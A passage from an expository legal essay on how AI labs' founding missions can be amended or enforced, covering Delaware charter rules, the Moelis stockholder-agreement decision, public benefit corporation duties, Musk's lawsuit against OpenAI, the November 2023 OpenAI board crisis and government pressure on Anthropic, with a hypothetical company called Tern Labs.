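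*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student note published in the NYU Journal of Law & Business a year before Fried and Reiter's paper, drew a much more favorable lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It found that the independent directors' formal control of board seats had protected the company's mission far better than contractual promises had. But it also said the company's sale in 2000 "sealed its fate", and urged founders with a social purpose to keep control.

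The note appeared before Magnum rewrote the bylaws. Control of the seats had by then lasted 25 years, but it failed once the owner changed the rules on who could hold them. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected on this point because OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for bylaw changes that disproportionately harm the Class N holder.

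## Who can amend or enforce a founding arrangement

Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost their seats because the owner could change the bylaws, and lost most of their lawsuit because a judge found that they could not sue on the company's behalf. Any founding promise can fail in the same two ways, either because someone has the power to change it or because nobody has the right to enforce it. In Delaware, a right that the charter gives to a special class of shares is hard to remove, but a public benefit corporation's duty to the public is very hard to enforce. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the best-known attempt to enforce a promise made when an AI lab was founded, failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

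### Changing the charter

At Tern Labs, Ana cannot amend the charter to abolish the trust's special share without the trustees' consent. Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law protects them by giving a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would change the number or par value of its shares, or make its "powers, preferences, or special rights" worse. The class has this vote even if its shares normally carry none. A charter can waive the vote on the number of shares but not the vote on harmful changes to the class's rights.

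Delaware's Supreme Court reads the section narrowly. In a 2024 case, holders of nonvoting stock in Snap and Fox argued that they should have had a class vote on amendments that shielded the companies' officers from some lawsuits. The court disagreed because the right to sue belonged to every stockholder and was not a special right of their class. In a 1942 case, the court let the Dickey Clay company create a new class of stock that ranked ahead of an old one without the old class's consent. The old class had kept its rights and lost only its position relative to others.

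After these rulings, a guardian's power can depend on a few words. Suppose Tern's charter says that the trust elects three directors, and its bylaws set the size of the board at five. Ana has 81% of the ordinary votes, so she could expand the board to nine and fill the four new seats. The trust would still elect three directors, but Ana would have six. The trustees might persuade a court that she had acted unfairly, but they would be much safer if the charter let the trust elect a majority of the board whatever its size. When Anthropic's board grew from five seats to seven, its trust gained a fourth seat.

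The table shows how much depends on where Tern puts a promise to test its models before release.

| Where the promise is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | The board, by majority vote | Usually nobody |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and the board if the charter allows | Stockholders |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder | Either of them |
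| Charter | The board and stockholders together, plus any class whose special rights would suffer | Stockholders |

A board can drop a safety policy days after adopting it. The stated benefit of a public benefit corporation (PBC) is better protected because it is in the charter, but usually no class of shares has a special right to it. Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed two-thirds of the votes to give up its status. It now needs only an ordinary charter amendment, unless its charter requires more, so a controlling stockholder with a friendly board can end that status.

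### Agreements outside the charter

Founders and investors often put control rights in a private contract with the company, and such a contract needs no stockholder vote. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company, which later advised Delaware on OpenAI's restructuring, signed one with its founder, Ken Moelis. The contract gave him approval rights over most company decisions, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. A pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, ruled that only the charter, not a contract, could limit the board's authority in this way.

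Delaware's legislature responded to the ruling with "swift action", according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026). Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a stockholder by contract that it will not take certain actions without the consent of that stockholder or someone else. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include any term that would be unlawful in a charter.

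Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on January 20, 2026, but only because the pension fund challenging the agreement had sued too late. A court can strike down a void agreement at any time, but a voidable one only if someone challenges it before the time limit. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that an agreement is void only if the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. Moelis could have put the same rights in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The court applied a three-year limit, and the fund had waited nine years. The fund also lost a $6 million award of legal fees, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

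The court did not decide whether the founder's rights had been valid or address the substance of section 122(18), as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes. But Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder for stockholders to challenge agreements that grant such rights.

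Section 122(18) can help a mission guardian such as the OpenAI Foundation. Because the Foundation is a stockholder of OpenAI Group, the section probably gives a firm legal basis to the contract under which the Foundation's safety committee approves the company's safety measures. But the Foundation and OpenAI Group could agree to end that contract, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. An investor can use the same section to obtain vetoes that a private company never has to publish.

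### Suing a controlling stockholder

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made it harder to win a different kind of lawsuit, one that challenges a company's deal with the person who controls it. Suppose Ana has Tern pay $50 million for a robotics company she owns. Under the earlier rules, she needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the unconnected stockholders, or she had to prove that the price was fair. Now either approval is enough, unless she is buying out the other stockholders.

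The 2025 law also narrows the definition of a controlling stockholder to exclude anyone who has less than a third of the votes and no right to choose most of the directors. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, so it would fall outside the definition however much influence its computing contracts gave it.

Stockholders who suspect wrongdoing usually begin by demanding company records. The new law largely limits them to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, but at an AI company the first signs of trouble are more likely to be in engineers' messages.

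These changes matter more for money than for safety. Suits against controlling stockholders mostly concern conflicts of interest, and even the old rules did little about a founder who released a dangerous model but stood to gain only what every other stockholder did.

### Why the public cannot enforce a public benefit

Under section 362 of Delaware's corporation law, a public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit with other interests but does not set how much weight each should get. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict.

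Suppose Tern is a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is making hospitals safer. Its directors approve a new model after a short discussion that covers only revenue. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and Leila, a nurse there, wants to hold the directors to Tern's mission. Under Section 365, the directors owe her no duty on account of her interest in the public benefit, so a court would dismiss her claim.

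Leila could try to sue as a stockholder instead. Section 367 requires the people who bring such a case to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them, which would cost $20 million if Tern is worth $1 billion. If she found the money, or allies among the staff who own shares, she might win an order that the board reconsider, but most charters protect directors from paying damages for an honest failure to balance competing interests. She could separately sue Tern for the harm the attack did to her, but the court would then decide whether Tern caused the harm, not whether it kept its promise.

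To sue over a listed company's mission, shareholders must hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a listing makes the mission much easier to enforce. At the $500 billion valuation implied by OpenAI's restructuring, a plaintiff would need about $10 billion of its stock, but only $2 million if OpenAI listed. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a thousand small investors could pool.

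Anthropic's own trust probably could not bring this kind of case, because its single Class T share is far less than the 2% of the company that the wording of section 367 requires. The trustees would have to replace the directors they appointed instead, which is quicker than suing. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI's equity, so it could sue as well as dismiss directors.

The law mostly leaves a PBC's leaders free to choose between mission and profit. Fried and Reiter point out that any duties the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic owe to investors do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit. In most PBCs, little stops directors from putting profit ahead of the mission either.

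### Charities and purpose trusts

State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and Pennsylvania's went to court over Hershey in that role. Donors traditionally could not sue, because money they had given outright was no longer theirs and because courts worried that charities would spend their funds defending themselves against unhappy supporters.

California has moved away from the traditional rule. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling in Musk's case published by FindLaw, traces the change to *Holt*, a 1964 decision. In *Holt*, the state's Supreme Court let trustees of a medical college sue, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. In 2005, an appeals court allowed a donor to sue over a professorship in heart surgery research that the donor had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university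 never hired a qualified professor, and under the terms of the gift, the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the conditions.

A California statute also lets a charity's own officers and directors sue over misuse of its assets. The judge in Musk's case held that the statute could apply to OpenAI because its charity operated and held its assets in California, even though it is a Delaware corporation. By the same reasoning, a single dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could probably sue the others.

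Attorneys general do not normally oversee a purpose trust that is not a charity, so it depends on the enforcers named in the trust document. In Anthropic's trust, these are the company and its long-standing stockholders. Tern's founders could choose someone who owned no shares, such as a retired judge, and give her a budget and the right to see the trustees' records. If they forgot to say who would replace her, the trust could be left with no enforcer.

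### Musk's claim as a donor

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. By November his complaint contained 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided the case in two, putting the claims about the founding promises before the competition law claims.

Musk's main claim was that his gifts, about $38 million, had created a charitable trust. He said he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. A gift for a specific charitable purpose can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's money came with no conditions, so he had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

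In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit. She said whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor cannot stop a charity from converting to a for-profit without a binding contract.

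OpenAI then asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he did, relying on the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law by legal scholars. The third edition lets the person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it, reversing the second edition's rule. OpenAI objected that California's courts had never adopted the change, but she found that they generally follow the newer edition.

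The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost his connection to his gifts because much of the money had gone through donor-advised funds. The managers of these accounts legally own the money and pass it to charities on the donor's advice. She answered that under such a rule, only the state could enforce the terms of many charitable gifts.

Gonzalez Rogers left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached the two conditions. Some of the documents were evidence against his claim. OpenAI disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption, and it stated in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals would breach no obligation to anyone else.

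The ruling also put Microsoft at risk of liability. Someone who helps another person breach a duty can be liable, but only if they have actual knowledge of the breach. In 2018, after hearing of Altman's commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The judge thought this and other evidence strong enough for a trial. Investors in a company controlled by a charity therefore have good reason to ask what the charity promised its donors.

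### The trial and the time limit

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and as much as $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. His expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

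The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict on May 18, 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim and filed in August 2024, so he would lose if he had discovered the alleged breach, or should have discovered it, before August 2021.

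OpenAI had plenty of evidence that Musk knew earlier. Altman had sent him the terms of the capped-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Microsoft announced its first investment that July. In September 2020, 11 months before the cut-off, he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand the full extent until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. The January ruling gives this some support, because the court found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or told him that the charity had transferred substantially all its intellectual property. The 2023 deal let Microsoft collect up to $60 billion on its new investment, before annual increases in the cap.

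Gradual change makes a founding promise hard to enforce. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the charity was still in control and that investors' profits were capped, but by 2024 the same donor would have been too late. A guardian who receives regular information can object at each step, but an outsider who relies on announcements may have to sue early with a weak case or wait for a stronger one and risk suing too late.

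### What the verdict left open

The jury's role was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims because they were filed too late. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "substantive", while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit "technical". Savitt had a point, since a time limit stops someone from holding back a claim until a competitor succeeds. But no court has decided whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts or whether OpenAI broke them.

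Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2020 is a question of fact. The advisory jury could complicate the appeal. The law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the Ninth Circuit would look to the judge's own findings. In July the judge issued an order that could let Musk's competition claims go forward, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), but those claims do not depend on what OpenAI promised in 2015.

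The January ruling on who can sue may matter more than the verdict. Other donors to California charities can cite it, but it is one trial judge's reading of state law and does not bind other courts. It would help only donors who can show they gave for a specific purpose.

The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, whereas Musk had three, and so could still sue over the 2019 transfers in 2028. That is unlikely because the state agreed, with conditions, to the 2025 restructuring.

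A future donor to an AI charity could avoid most of Musk's difficulties with a written gift agreement. It would state what the money was for and send any remainder to another charity if the recipient abandoned that purpose, much as with the Los Angeles professorship. It would also require the charity to notify the donor before moving its main assets. The donor would then have a document to show a court and would know when the three years began.

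## When staff, suppliers or governments outweigh formal control

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as they had the legal right to do. Five days later they agreed to take him back, and all but one of them gave up their seats. No court or stockholder had overruled them, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, had offered those staff jobs. In 2026 the American government put pressure on Anthropic without having any control rights in the company.

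### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. It fully controlled the business, and a majority could remove any director. On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

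The board fired Altman by video call at noon on Friday. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that he had warned the board that announcing the news in a blog post would cause chaos, and that the board said it was too late to stop it (Lopatto, 2026). In the post, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

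Fried and Reiter note that Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Within 24 hours Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar.

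The directors were also losing the support of their own managers. Executives told them that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors' duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. McCauley later testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

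On Sunday D'Angelo tried to get his colleagues to agree on a compromise, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him it would not work. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. It also offered a job to every OpenAI employee, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports.

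By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first, although she had told Altman overnight that a letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Nadella said that day that OpenAI's governance had to change and that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

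The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. It had no vote on who the new directors would be, but jurors in 2026 saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

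The board kept its legal powers throughout. Four directors remained after Friday, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. Only the directors could elect directors, so nobody else could have replaced them if they had refused to resign.

### What later testimony changed

The directors' own accounts are more about whether they could believe Altman than about the fight described in early press reports, between directors who feared AI and a chief executive in a hurry to sell it. In December 2023 Toner said only that they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023). By May 2024 she was more specific, saying that all four had concluded they could not trust what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial, Altman told the jury that he was honest, while Toner, in video testimony, described a pattern of behavior with "no one single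 cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Outside directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building, so the board's trust in the chief executive was hard to separate from safety. The board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

Murati played a much larger part in Altman's dismissal than was publicly known in 2023. Before the dismissal, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in October 2025 that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Murati stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related", so she did not see them as safety concerns.

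The memo was also weaker than its length suggests. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's view of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it, and two years later still did not know whether the review had happened. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips such a review and misleads people about it, even if the model proves safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

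Sutskever also said that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking over. He recalled the other directors being much more supportive than he was, and Anthropic raising practical obstacles. Toner disputed his account of the directors' views and denied arranging the call with Anthropic, according to Marketing AI Institute. In both accounts, the board had already dismissed Altman when it discussed who might run OpenAI, and it had little time left to choose.

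### What the directors were up against

Staff have the most power when they can leave together. The board could have replaced 70 people, but if 700 had resigned, it would have had the model weights, the code and the computing contract with hardly anyone to use them. Workers rarely make such a threat, because each risks being the only one to quit. Microsoft removed most of that risk by promising everyone a job.

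An employee who leaves alone has much less influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that she learned in 2024 that the company was dissolving her team. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work, but all she could do was resign.

Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. In February 2024 OpenAI completed a sale that let them sell stock to Thrive at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review (2025). During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of plans to buy employees' stock and considering valuing the stock at zero.

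It is unclear how much this influenced the signatories. In their letter, they complained that the board had damaged the company and its mission. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity and signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. But he had a lot to lose financially, and by 2026 he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

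Microsoft's leverage came from supplying OpenAI's computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft did not need to threaten this, because its licence to OpenAI's technology let it carry on without OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its partner if Altman went back and gain his team if he did not. The board could offer Microsoft almost nothing that it could not get from Altman. Nadella testified that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

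Altman's power depended on other people's support. He had lost his job and his vote, but the board could not find a successor whom the staff would accept. It appointed two in three days. The first, Murati, supported Altman. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The second, Shear, came from outside the company.

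### The "amoral drift" argument

Oliver Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies can come to put profit ahead of their founders' other aims. For example, a buyer might offer $15 a share for a clean company trading at $10, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A stockholder with a thousand of its billion shares may dislike pollution, but she takes the money because her decision will not change the outcome. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first to keep their jobs.

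The Harvard note argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against stockholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers they had given a stake in future profits. Employees paid only a salary usually prefer a cautious company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Owning stock gives them more to gain from the gamble, and unlike ordinary investors, they can also stop doing work the company depends on. The note concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable.

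The argument fits November 2023 well, but the note describes its own account of the crisis as speculative. Employees may have followed Altman because they trusted him, or because they blamed the board for the chaos. Staff and investors also did not get everything they might have wanted afterwards. In 2025, after talks with two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the charity's control, though it removed the caps on profit.

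Anthropic may be a better test, because its founders can now apparently overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees side with them. If the note is right, employees who own stock will tend to side with the founders.

### Could better preparation have saved the board?

Much of what went wrong was avoidable. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella said he could not get clear reasons from the directors and called the episode "amateur city". The Harvard note accepts that the board may have misjudged its position, partly because it was far removed from the staff's daily work and from the company's dependence on Microsoft.

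Better-prepared directors would have questioned the managers named in Sutskever's memo and chosen a successor willing to defend the decision in public. They would have given staff concrete examples on the first day and assured Microsoft that its products would keep running. These steps might have changed the outcome, because the staff's letter objected specifically to how the board had dismissed Altman.

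But preparation takes time, and the directors had reason to keep their plans secret. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. That majority was fragile. Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out after she published a paper that favored Anthropic's approach to safety, and Sutskever admitted that he had once supported her removal. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote to dismiss him would have tied 3–3.

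Even if the board had communicated better, the staff would still have had the same stock and the same offer from Microsoft. Fewer of them would probably have signed the letter, but nobody can say whether enough would have stayed to keep OpenAI running.

### Pressure from the American government

Staff and suppliers can refuse to work with a company, but a government can also use the law against it. Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* examines the confrontation between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands under a leader willing to put the whole business at risk. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had more elaborate rules to protect its mission. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction, not the companies' legal form.

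The case shows that elaborate governance rules do not make a company stand up to a government. It is weaker evidence that legal form was irrelevant, because it compares only two companies, which differed in much besides their leaders' convictions, and OpenAI may have objected in private. Legal form also helps determine whose convictions count. In February 2026 outside investors elected only one of Anthropic's directors, and Amazon and Google had no votes, so investors who thought Dario Amodei was endangering their money could not easily have replaced him. An equally determined chief executive might have lost his job at a company where investors elected most of the directors.

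Relying on conviction is also risky, because no charter can guarantee that the next chief executive will have it. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be skilled at gaining power, and that it would be very hard for a saint to get there.

Conviction may not help a company much against a binding government order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. For those 19 days, the government had the kind of veto that a golden share might have given it, without owning one. Even a unanimous vote by Anthropic's founders and trustees to keep the models on sale would not have changed the order.

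### Terms that would weaken each kind of leverage

Founders can prepare for some of this pressure when they write their first contracts. The table gives one possible term for each kind.

| Source of leverage | Possible founding term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can leave together | Investors and suppliers agree not to hire staff for a year after a change of chief executive | Other companies can still hire them |
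| Staff with valuable stock | More pay in cash, or stock that depends on safety goals | A young company has little cash, and safety is hard to measure |
| One supplier of computing power | A second supplier, and no right to suspend service over a change of managers | Two suppliers may cost more than one |
| A founder thought irreplaceable | A successor whom the outside directors choose and brief every year | The successor may side with the founder |
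| A government | Guardians receive notice of its demands, and directors must approve any voluntary concession | A lawful order still binds the company |

A promise by Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's staff would have mattered most in November 2023, because Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. Competition law limits such promises, so lawyers would have to keep the clause short and tie it closely to the investment. OpenAI could probably have obtained the promise more easily in 2019, when Microsoft first invested, than after it came to depend on Microsoft's computers.

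Linking stock to safety is hard. The Harvard note suggests awards that pay out more shares after about three years if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. Whoever judges the results would then set everyone's pay, so the note favors an outside body such as Anthropic's trust over a board that might itself drift from those goals. Some dangers would also appear long after the three years.

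The note's other idea is to borrow money for salaries on terms that penalize a change of mission. Suppose Tern Labs borrows $50 million at low interest from lenders who support its mission, and the loan converts into a fifth of the company's stock if Tern abandons it. Ana's 30% stake would then shrink to 24%, and employees' stakes would also shrink by a fifth, so they would all have a reason to resist the change. But few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of a mission, and an AI company may need billions.
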